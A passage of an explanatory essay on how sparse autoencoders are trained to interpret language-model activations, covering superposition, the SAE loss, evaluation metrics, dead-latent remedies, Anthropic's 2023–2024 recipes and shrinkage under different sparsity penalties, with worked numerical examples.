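# How sparse autoencoder training setups are chosen, and why the field is called pre-paradigmatic

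## What a sparse autoencoder is and what must be decided to train one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger one represents. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a very long list, and training adjusts the list until the sum comes close to the original. When the method works, people can recognise what many of the parts stand for. For example, one might be present whenever the text is in Arabic script, and another whenever it is a string of DNA letters. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's outputs by working out the computation inside it.

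Training an SAE requires many choices, and researchers have not agreed on how to make them or how to test the result. The essay *mech interp lacks good paradigms* calls mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards of success.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one neuron. The texts that activate a neuron often have nothing in common, so it is hard to interpret the vector by working out what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds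 to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It assumes that a network represents each feature (a property of the input such as "this is French") as a direction in the space of activations. The activation is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions. These features interfere with one another, because a feature that is present makes every feature whose direction overlaps with its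 own look faintly present too. If only a few features are present at once, the interference is usually small enough to filter out.

Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They trained one to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

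Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two features start on separate neurons and their directions are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues calculated that training can also favour a polysemantic neuron without superposition. In their example, a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token, and four mutually exclusive features each call for a different token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

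SAEs grew out of the superposition hypothesis, but they don't strictly depend on it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) points out that an accurate, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if part of the model's computation works some other way.

### One forward pass

An SAE has one hidden layer, whose units are called latents. There are usually many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which blurs the important distinction between a unit in the SAE (a latent) and the thing in the model that researchers hope it has captured (a feature).

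Write x for the activation. The encoder turns it into a list f of latent activations, and the decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

W and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector which that latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The basic training loss has two terms:

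loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the trainer picks. The trainer would prefer to penalize the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so the penalty uses the sum instead. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every latent activation and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

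Numbers make this easier to see. Take a two-dimensional activation and three latents whose directions sit 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the model has exactly these three features. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, both offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

On the first token only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, so x = (2, 0). The encoder multiplies x with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and ReLU deletes them, leaving f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which is exactly right. The squared error is 0, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.2. (Further training would lower that 2 to 1.95, because a slightly wrong answer costs less than the penalty it saves; this bias is called shrinkage.)

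On the second token, features 1 and 2 are present at strength 1, so x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU changes the −1 to 0, giving f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The correct two latents are active, but at half their proper strength, because d₁ and d₂ point partly in opposite directions and partly cancel. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), the squared error is 0.25, the penalty is 0.1, and the loss is 0.35.

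Sparsity makes it possible to recover the features. If all three were present at equal strength, their vectors would add up to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that token from one with no features.

A real SAE does the same thing at a different size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

### How researchers score the result

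Four measurements recur in nearly every comparison of SAEs. The two tokens above are enough to illustrate most of them.

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. The first token used one latent and the second used two, so L0 is 1.5.

Normalised reconstruction error is the average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. In the example, the average squared error is 0.125. The mean of the two activations is (1.25, 0.43), and guessing it every time gives an error of 0.75, so the normalised error is 0.125 / 0.75, or about 0.17. Some papers instead report 1 minus this value, here about 0.83, as explained variance.

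Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. It is computed from three values of the model's prediction loss: with the real activation, with the reconstruction, and with zeros in place of the activation. If these were 3.0, 3.2 and 13.0, the reconstruction would raise the loss by 0.2 and the zeros would raise it by 10, so loss recovered would be 98%.

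That percentage overstates how much an SAE captures, because deleting a whole layer's activation damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and its loss recovered was 98.2%. They also worked out that GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in was only as good as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

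Dead latents are latents that have stopped activating on any input. In the example, d₃ was inactive on both tokens, but two tokens are too few to show that it is dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens. When they took no steps to prevent this, up to 90% of latents died. Dead latents waste computation and leave the SAE effectively much smaller than its nominal size.

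There is a tradeoff between L0 and reconstruction error, because an SAE that can use more latents per token can copy the activation more closely. A single SAE's error is therefore hard to judge on its own, so papers plot results for several SAEs. Researchers train the same kind of SAE with different values of λ and plot each one as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis. The curve through the best points, called the Pareto frontier, shows the lowest error the method reached at each L0.

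Points nearer the bottom left are better, or nearer the top left if the vertical axis shows loss recovered. Suppose method A reaches an error of 0.20 at an L0 of 50, while method B reaches 0.15 at an L0 of 50 and 0.20 at an L0 of 30. B then makes a quarter less error than A with the same number of active latents, and it matches A's error with 30 active latents instead of 50. B is a Pareto improvement if its error curve lies below A's at every L0. If the curves cross, each method is better at some L0 values, and a paper that shows only part of the L0 range can make either look better.

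Both methods should also have the same width, meaning the same number of latents. A wider SAE has more directions available and reaches a lower error more easily, so Gao and colleagues consider comparisons of error across widths unfair.

### What the trainer has to decide

| Decision | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Layer | Which activations the SAE reconstructs. Gao and colleagues chose a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to hold many features but before the model specialises in predicting the next token. |
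| Data | Which text the language model reads while it produces activations. An SAE cannot learn a feature that never occurs in that text. |
| Width | How many latents there are. Bricken and colleagues tried everything from 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. |
| Activation function | How the encoder's raw output becomes latent activations. ReLU is the basic choice; Gao and colleagues keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. |
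| Penalty | What the loss charges for besides error, and how much. With an L1 penalty the trainer sets λ and finds out afterwards what L0 it produced. |
| Initialisation | The weights before training starts. Gao and colleagues start the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, which helps to keep latents alive. |
| Learning rate | How far each training step moves the weights. |
| Batch size | How many activations the trainer averages over in each step. Larger batches give steadier steps, and fewer of them from the same data. |
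| Number of tokens | How long training lasts. The SAE on GPT-4 saw 40 billion tokens. |

Trying just three options for each of these nine decisions would take 19,683 training runs, so nobody tries them all. The decisions also depend on one another. Gao and colleagues found that the largest workable learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, and that on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, the number of tokens needed to finish training rises roughly as the width to the power 0.6. If a trainer doubles the width and changes nothing else, the old learning rate and training length will suit the autoencoder less well. An ablation, the standard experiment in which a researcher changes one component to measure what it contributes, can mislead for the same reason. The new component may look bad only because the other settings suited the one it replaced.

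### No answer key

These settings are hard to choose because there is no reliable way to tell a good SAE from a bad one. Engineers in other parts of machine learning face just as many settings, but they can pick whatever does best on a test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes an ideal test for SAEs, which is that for every feature direction in the network, some latent should have nearly the same direction. Nobody can run this test on a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three (any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and worked with the last without committing to it.

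The training loss is a proxy for finding the model's own features. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, in the hope that the easiest way to achieve this is to learn those features. Gao and colleagues describe a case where this fails. An SAE with infinitely many latents, spread so densely that every possible activation has one pointing straight at it, would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent per token. That is the best possible score on the plot, but the SAE would reveal nothing about how the model works.

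Bricken and colleagues looked for a better metric. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE together with its data, but it generally did not match how interpretable the latents seemed to them. Instead, they read latents by eye, counted how many were alive and how often they fired, checked the reconstruction error, and tested on toy models with known features. Such measures can disagree, in which case the right L0 depends on what the SAE is for. When Gao and colleagues raised L0, simple descriptions of the text that activates a latent became less accurate, while individual latents became better at picking out known properties such as sentiment.

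The toy models in that mixture are the only case where the true features are known, because whoever generates the data also chooses the features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) supplies artificial activations, and its standard model has 16,384 known feature directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a smaller test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 of them active at a time. The experimenters gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, two settings that a trainer working on a language model has to guess. Three of the designs then in use reached explained variances of 0.67 to 0.73 but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth, which keeps the k largest values, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well while finding almost none of the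 features, and on a language model only the reconstruction can be scored. It does not show that SAEs fail to the same degree on real models, because random directions are a crude stand-in for whatever a language model has learned.

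## The first recipes, from 2023 to April 2024

Two teams published SAEs trained on language models within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023: Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Both used the ReLU encoder and L1 penalty described above, held every decoder direction at length 1, and trained with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

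A member of Cunningham's team called the overlap a form of replication in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, and also noted that both teams were following an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. The teams' agreement on an L1 penalty therefore came partly from that report, so it is weak evidence that the penalty was the best choice available.

### Where the two 2023 setups differed

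Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, the vector that passes through a language model's layers, each of which adds to it. They used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They tied the weights, making the encoder's matrix the transpose of the decoder's. They did this because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it, and because tying halves the memory the SAE needs. Each run made one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations at a learning rate of 0.001, and finished in under an hour on a single graphics card.

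The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When the team spliced one into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty.) The results also didn't point to a best value of λ. Error rose smoothly as L0 fell, with no bend that might mark a natural place to stop. The team read this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments.

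The recipe did worse on layers of neurons, where many latents died. In an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for the team's automated interpretation method to work. More latents stayed active when the team untied the weights, but the team had no reliable way to prevent latents from dying.

Bricken and colleagues trained only on neuron activations, in a one-layer language model, and never tied the encoder and decoder weights. They had found that the differences between the encoder and decoder were useful. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. These latents had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart, which made the three kinds of text easier to distinguish.

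They also trained for much longer, running a million steps of 8,192 activations each, more than 160 times the data in Cunningham's largest runs. The team found that more data made latents subjectively "sharper", and that it was important to shuffle the activations and never repeat one. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov later found, however, in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, that once a stored set of activations is varied enough, training on it repeatedly works about as well as collecting fresh ones. They tested newer SAE designs, not the L1 recipe of 2023.

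To hold each decoder direction at a fixed length of 1, Bricken and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that would lengthen or shorten it before passing the gradient to Adam. This gave a small but real reduction in loss compared with simply resetting the length after every training step. Resetting discards any change in length, but Adam bases its next step on a running average of past gradients, which would still include the part that caused the discarded change.

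It is hard to say how much each of these choices contributed. The team ran ablations at different stages of the project, and the changes could interact, so they published no rigorous comparison and instead offered "intuition and anecdotal evidence" for each one.

### Bringing dead latents back

A latent that stops activating usually cannot recover by itself. If the encoder's output for it is negative on every input, ReLU always turns that output into zero. Small changes to the latent's weights don't change the result, so the weights get no gradient. The L1 penalty makes latents more likely to stop activating because it pushes every active latent towards zero, including those whose decoder directions are still random and don't yet help the reconstruction.

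Bricken and colleagues dealt with the problem by resampling, which gives a dead latent a new starting point chosen from the inputs that the SAE handles worst. They did this four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. List the latents that have not activated in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
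4. For each dead latent, draw one input, scale it to length 1 and make it the new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, at one-fifth of the average length for living latents, and set its encoder offset to zero.
6. Clear Adam's stored averages for every weight that has changed.

The revived latent's encoder weights are small, so it responds weakly at first and disrupts the rest of the SAE less. In the team's tests, resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights. But the loss jumped after each round of resampling, and training broke down if the rounds were too close together.

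Anthropic's interpretability team soon proposed a replacement. It published the idea in an informal series of research notes, which it asked readers to treat like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting. The method, called ghost gradients or "ghost grads", appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024. It leaves the dead latents' weights in place and adds a term to the loss that supplies the missing training signal:

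1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed.
2. Run it again using only the dead latents, here meaning those that have not activated for 2 million tokens. Replace ReLU with the exponential function.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this output and the residual.
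5. Scale that error to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

In steps 3 and 5, the scaling factors count as constants when the trainer computes gradients.

The exponential gives dead latents a gradient because its slope is never zero. If the encoder's output for a dead latent is −2, ReLU's value and slope are both 0, so the latent gets no gradient, whereas the exponential's value and slope are both about 0.14. Because the dead latents' output is only half as long as the residual, making it larger usually brings it closer to the target. The gradient therefore tends to raise the encoder's outputs until the latents activate under ReLU again, and to turn their decoder directions towards what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

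Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left few latents dead, and often none. At an equal number of living latents, they did at least as well as resampling. They roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but very large SAEs could end up with over half their latents dead even with resampling. When resampling leaves half the latents dead, the two methods need about the same compute per living latent. For example, training an SAE with 100,000 latents, half of them dead, takes about as much compute as using ghost gradients to train one with 50,000 latents, all of them living.

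*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had tried to replicate the result and found ghost gradients worse than resampling. In the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the Anthropic team that invented the method disclosed a bug in its code. The bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients for a while. Fixing it made the training loss worse, which means some of the benefit had come from applying the extra term to latents that had not had time to die. The team added that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and that it did not understand well when or why they helped.

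Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of March 2024 withdrew several earlier recommendations, including ghost gradients. They no longer brought a meaningful improvement after bug fixes and other changes to the training process.

### Conmy's ranking of five components

Anyone who wanted to copy the 2023 recipe had to guess which parts were essential. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, tried to find out in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. He trained SAEs on a one-layer (1L) model built by another researcher, Neel Nanda, and judged them by L0 and loss recovered. He then ranked five components of the recipe by importance.

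**Width** came first, and Conmy pointed to plots by Bricken and colleagues in which wider SAEs reached better combinations of L0 and loss recovered. He worried that the SAE they mostly analysed was too narrow, because it recovered only about 79% of the loss. He wanted to see over 90%, because the measure makes SAEs look better than they are.

**Resampling** came second. The loss recovered rose sharply after each round of resampling, while L0 jumped and then settled only slightly above its old value. Conmy also trained several SAEs with 131,000 latents, resetting dead latents to ordinary random weights. L0 fell slightly, but the loss recovered fell a lot.

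His own addition was **learning rate warmup**, in which he cut the learning rate to a tenth at the start of training and after each round of resampling, then raised it back to normal over 1,000 steps. This improved loss recovered at both widths he tried, though less than resampling did.

The learning rate itself mattered less. Lower rates produced fewer dead latents early on, but the runs seemed to be heading for a higher L0 without recovering more loss, so Conmy settled on 0.0012. Bricken and colleagues had favoured lower rates, but only when training was long enough. Conmy had stopped his low-rate runs early, so the two findings may not conflict.

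**Shuffling** came last. He normally mixed activations in a buffer of about 524,000 tokens and expected training to be much worse without it, but the three SAEs he trained without the buffer were all on the Pareto frontier. His data loader still shuffled the order of the documents, which made neighbouring batches slightly less alike. He did not recommend giving up shuffling.

Conmy acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. He said he had written the post quickly and had not tried to find faults in his findings. He chose L0 and loss recovered as metrics because interpretability and usefulness, which he considered more important, were much harder to measure. Most runs used about 245 million tokens, around 3% of what Bricken and colleagues had used, although he thought the scores had mostly levelled off by then. His test set was also smaller than he wanted.

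The ranking also mixes different kinds of choices. Width depends mainly on how much computation is available, while resampling repairs a fault in the training process. The repair has no value once the fault is gone, and Anthropic's next recipe left out resampling, which Conmy had ranked second.

### Anthropic's April 2024 recipe

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024 described a complete new training setup. The table compares it with the one Bricken and colleagues had published six months earlier.

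| Setting | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | The activation minus the decoder's offset | The activation itself |
| Decoder directions | Fixed length of 1 | Any length, with the length included in the penalty |
| Starting weights | Default random values | Decoder directions random, usually about 0.1 long; encoder the transpose of the decoder |
| Starting offsets | Decoder offset at the geometric median of the data | Zero |
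| Learning rate | No gain from lowering it during training | 0.00005 by default, falling in a straight line to zero over the last 20% of steps |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default |
| Dead latents | Four rounds of resampling | No treatment |

The new loss was

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … )

where ‖d₁‖ is the length of the first latent's decoder direction. The team believed this was the most important change it had made.

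Once the decoder directions can vary in length, the penalty has to include that length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by pairing smaller activations with longer directions, as mentioned earlier. On the first token of the worked example, one latent was active at strength 2 with the direction (1, 0), and the plain L1 penalty was 0.2. If the activation is divided by ten and the direction is multiplied by ten, the reconstruction is still (2, 0), but the plain penalty drops to 0.02. Under the new loss, the penalty stays at 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2.

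The 2023 recipes blocked the same trick by fixing the length at 1. The two solutions are equivalent in theory, because any SAE trained under the new loss can be converted into one with unit-length directions and the same outputs and loss. Anthropic did this after training to simplify its analysis, multiplying each latent's encoder weights and offset by the length of its decoder direction and dividing the direction by that length. So the new loss does not make better SAEs possible. If it helps, it must make good ones easier to find, perhaps because training no longer involves correcting the directions at every step.

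Dropping the subtraction at the encoder's input also loses nothing in principle, since the encoder's own offset can make up for it. It may even have helped, because Anthropic had found in February that the subtraction created an unintended second way to switch latents off. Some neurons were only weakly active across the dataset, so the inputs they gave the encoder were nearly constant after the subtraction. By putting weight on those inputs, the encoder could create a negative offset in addition to its own.

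Anthropic also multiplied all activations by a single constant so that their average length was √n, where n is the number of dimensions (about 22.6 for 512 dimensions). This was meant to give λ the same meaning for language models of different sizes. Without rescaling, activations ten times longer would make the squared error a hundred times larger but the penalty only ten times larger, so the same λ would count for a tenth as much.

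The penalty weight λ rose linearly from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 steps in a default run. The team also capped the gradient's overall length at 1, but suspected that better starting weights would make this unnecessary. It admitted to choosing the initial length of the decoder directions "in an unprincipled way".

With this setup, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so the team dropped both resampling and ghost gradients. Increasing the penalty gradually would plausibly help, because training can turn each latent's direction towards something useful before the penalty for being active is high. But the team did not report which change was responsible.

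The team also trained SAEs with several million latents without trouble, whereas the 2023 setup had often produced a higher loss, many dead latents or many near-duplicates at large widths. The team still expected to find improvements and listed shrinkage among the open problems. That summer, two newer designs did better than an L1 SAE in Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2025 described further changes.

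### The same coefficient at different sites

Anthropic published results for SAEs trained on the neurons of a one-layer model, the neurons in the third layer of a four-layer model, and the residual stream after that layer. Every SAE had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps.

| Site | λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, neurons | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
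| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, neurons | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

Even with rescaled data, λ did not reliably set L0. With λ at 2, L0 ranged from 82 to 264 depending on the site. L0 also responded to λ at different rates, so there is no simple conversion factor. Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 fivefold on the one-layer model's neurons and tenfold on the four-layer model's.

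Results from different sites would not be comparable even at the same L0. With λ at 5, the SAEs on the one-layer model's neurons and on the residual stream had similar L0 values, 39 and 33, but the residual stream SAE had about two and a half times the normalised error. An error of 0.16 could therefore be poor at one site and good at another.

### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

The Anthropic team judged changes to its setup mainly by the training loss. It compared runs across several values of λ, several widths, models of different sizes, and both neurons and the residual stream. It generally favored changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that left the loss about the same and made the setup simpler.

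This rule is workable, and testing under many conditions guards against adopting changes that help in only one of them. But it doesn't show which parts of the finished recipe matter. The team said it had not ablated every decision and that some simplifications were probably possible. Ghost gradients are a reason to take that seriously, since they helped in January but were useless by March, when the settings around them had changed.

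The rule also relies on the loss being a good guide to quality. The team acknowledged that it had focused on lowering the loss without addressing the fact that the loss is not what it ultimately cares about.

It had a practical reason for not using L0 instead. In some cases, it found that halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This can happen because the L1 penalty depends on the sum of the latent activations, not on how many latents are active. In the table's middle row for the four-layer model's neurons, about 70 active latents had activations that added up to 57, an average of 0.81 each. If 49 latents averaged 1.16 instead, the sum would be the same and L0 would be 30% lower.

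By the 1% rule, the two runs are equally good. On a plot of L0 against error, the second looks much better, even though both runs use the same method and about the same amount of compute. A paper that compares two methods on such a plot could therefore report an advantage that comes from how each was trained. This is a good reason to be careful with L0, but not to ignore it, because the L1 term is only a proxy for it.

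### Dividing computation between width and training time

In the same set of notes, Anthropic described how it chose the SAE's width (its number of latents) and the number of training steps. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so an SAE with 100,000 latents trained for 200,000 steps takes about as much compute as one with 200,000 latents trained for 100,000 steps. With a fixed amount of compute, a wider SAE has to be trained for fewer steps. The SAE needs enough latents to represent the features and enough steps to learn to use those latents.

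The team borrowed its method from scaling-law research, which uses small training runs to predict the best settings for large ones. It trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model, varying only the width and number of training steps. It scored each run by the squared error plus five times the L1 term. For each compute budget, it found the run with the lowest loss and noted its width and number of steps. The team could then use the trend in these settings to estimate the best ones for budgets too large to explore by trial and error.

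The method needs a single score for each run, so the choice of loss matters. Scores that use different values of λ can't be compared, because a higher λ raises the loss of the same SAE. The study can therefore recommend a width and a training length for a fixed λ, but not λ itself. The team chose λ by testing which values gave the most useful latents for its later analysis. It found similar patterns when it weighted the two terms of the loss differently or replaced L1 with L0.

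Anthropic expected the details to vary with the model, the layer and the other training settings, and advised other groups to run their own studies. The team fixed the learning rate, among other settings, and warned that tuning it together with width and training time might change the trends. The finding by Gao and colleagues that wider SAEs need lower learning rates supports this concern, because a rate that suits the narrow SAEs in such a study may be too high for the wide ones and make them look like a worse use of computation than they are. Anthropic also kept inspecting latents by eye, because it thought that the link between low loss and useful latents was imperfect and might not hold in large enough SAEs.

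## Early 2024: shrinkage and informal changes to the penalty

Every revision described so far kept the L1 penalty, although researchers already knew that it causes shrinkage, a bias that makes the values of active latents too low. During 2024 several researchers tried to fix this, either by changing the penalty or by correcting the SAE after training. They published most of these attempts as forum posts or short research notes.

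### Shrinkage in a single latent

Take an SAE with one latent, whose decoder direction has length 1, and suppose its feature is present at strength a. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

loss = (a − f)² + λf

Raising f changes the first term at the rate −2(a − f) and the second at the rate λ. The loss is lowest where the two rates cancel, which gives

f = a − λ/2

With a = 4 and λ = 2, the loss is lowest when the latent's activation is 3. The squared error is then 1 and the penalty is 6, for a loss of 7. The correct activation of 4 has no error, but its penalty brings the loss to 8. With the same λ, if a is 1 or less, the loss is lowest at zero, so the latent doesn't activate.

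A square-root penalty, λ√f, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it puts less pressure on strong latents. The same feature now reads about 3.74. A fixed cost of λ for each active latent, whatever its strength, gives exactly 4, because lowering f saves nothing unless f reaches zero. The SAE does better to drop the latent altogether if a² is less than λ. With λ = 2 throughout, the best readings are:

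| True strength | L1 penalty | Square-root penalty | Fixed cost per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.74 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.84 | 10 |

The last two penalties delete the feature at strength 1.2 that L1 keeps, so they aren't just weaker versions of L1. The square-root penalty removes everything below 1.5. An L1 penalty would need λ = 3 to do the same, and would then shrink the feature at strength 4 to 2.5.

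The fixed penalty has no slope for training to follow. The square-root penalty has one, but it becomes infinitely steep at zero. In this example, training pushes a latent that starts at 0.01 down to zero, even if its true strength is 4, because the loss has a second low point there. Training can therefore fail to reach a penalty's best solution, even when that solution is excellent.

### What a penalty assumes about activations

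A more principled way to choose a penalty is to derive it from a prior, which is an assumption about how often latents take each value. Let p(f) be the prior probability density of a latent having strength f. If each activation is a sum of features plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², then by Bayes' rule the most probable latent activations minimise the squared error plus the sum of −2σ² log p(f) over the latents. Any penalty therefore corresponds to some prior.

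In a list of project ideas, the safety organisation Apollo Research gave two examples of penalties that correspond to priors. An L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose density falls exponentially with strength. A penalty of log(1 + f²) corresponds to a Cauchy prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + f²) and falls much more slowly. If both have a scale of 1, a strength of 2 is about 3,000 times as likely as a strength of 10 under the Laplace prior, but only about 20 times as likely under the Cauchy prior. The Cauchy penalty therefore shrinks strong activations less. In the one-latent example with λ = 2, it lowers a strength of 10 by only 0.2, while the L1 penalty lowers it by 1.

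The Cauchy penalty doesn't push weak activations all the way to zero, because its slope at zero is zero. A feature with strength 0.3 would come out at about 0.1, whereas L1 would set it to zero. An SAE needs a prior that puts a lot of probability on exactly zero and still allows strong activations.

Apollo suggested working out how feature activations are distributed and deriving the penalty from that. This is hard because researchers mostly see those activations through SAEs, whose penalties have already altered them. In early 2024, researchers took the more practical approach of picking a penalty curve, or a fix for shrinkage, and trying it.

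### Repairing an SAE after training

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured shrinkage in SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70M. In five layers, the average reconstruction was 84% to 89% as long as the original activation. Their loss averaged the squared error over 512 dimensions and used a λ of 0.002, so the one-latent formula predicts that each latent shrinks by 0.002 × 512 / 2, or about 0.51. Some of the missing length may not be due to shrinkage, because an SAE with no latent for a feature leaves out that feature's contribution, which can also shorten the reconstruction.

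Wright and Sharkey's repair keeps the encoder frozen, multiplies each latent's activation by a trainable factor, and continues training without the sparsity penalty. The same latents remain active on the same tokens, so L0 can't change. Training only these factors and the decoder's offset reduced the error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap in perplexity between the original language model and the model with the SAE spliced in. Training the decoder directions as well reduced the error by 9% and the gap by 24%. To test whether the benefit came from longer training, they gave the unmodified SAEs the same amount of extra training with the penalty left on, which reduced the error by only 0.2% and the gap by only 0.5%.

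The results only partly matched the formula. As it predicts, weaker latents tended to need larger correction factors (the correlation between the logarithm of a latent's strength and its factor was −0.71). But the formula also predicts that how often a latent activates should make no difference, and the factor was strongly correlated with the logarithm of that frequency (0.79). The one-latent account leaves out something important about real SAEs, perhaps the interference between latents.

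Even the better repair closed only a quarter of the perplexity gap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested that this may be because SAEs trained with an L1 penalty learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling can't correct. They reported evidence that this happens in practice. Wright and Sharkey couldn't retrain the encoder too, because L0 rose sharply when they did so without a penalty.

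### Penalties that flatten out

In *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) started from a different problem, which was that a latent's strongest activations usually made sense to them but its weakest ones often came from unrelated text. They first tried deleting the weak activations from SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M-deduped, which was trained on text with duplicates removed. Setting every activation below a single threshold to zero could halve L0 while raising the language model's prediction loss by about 0.08.

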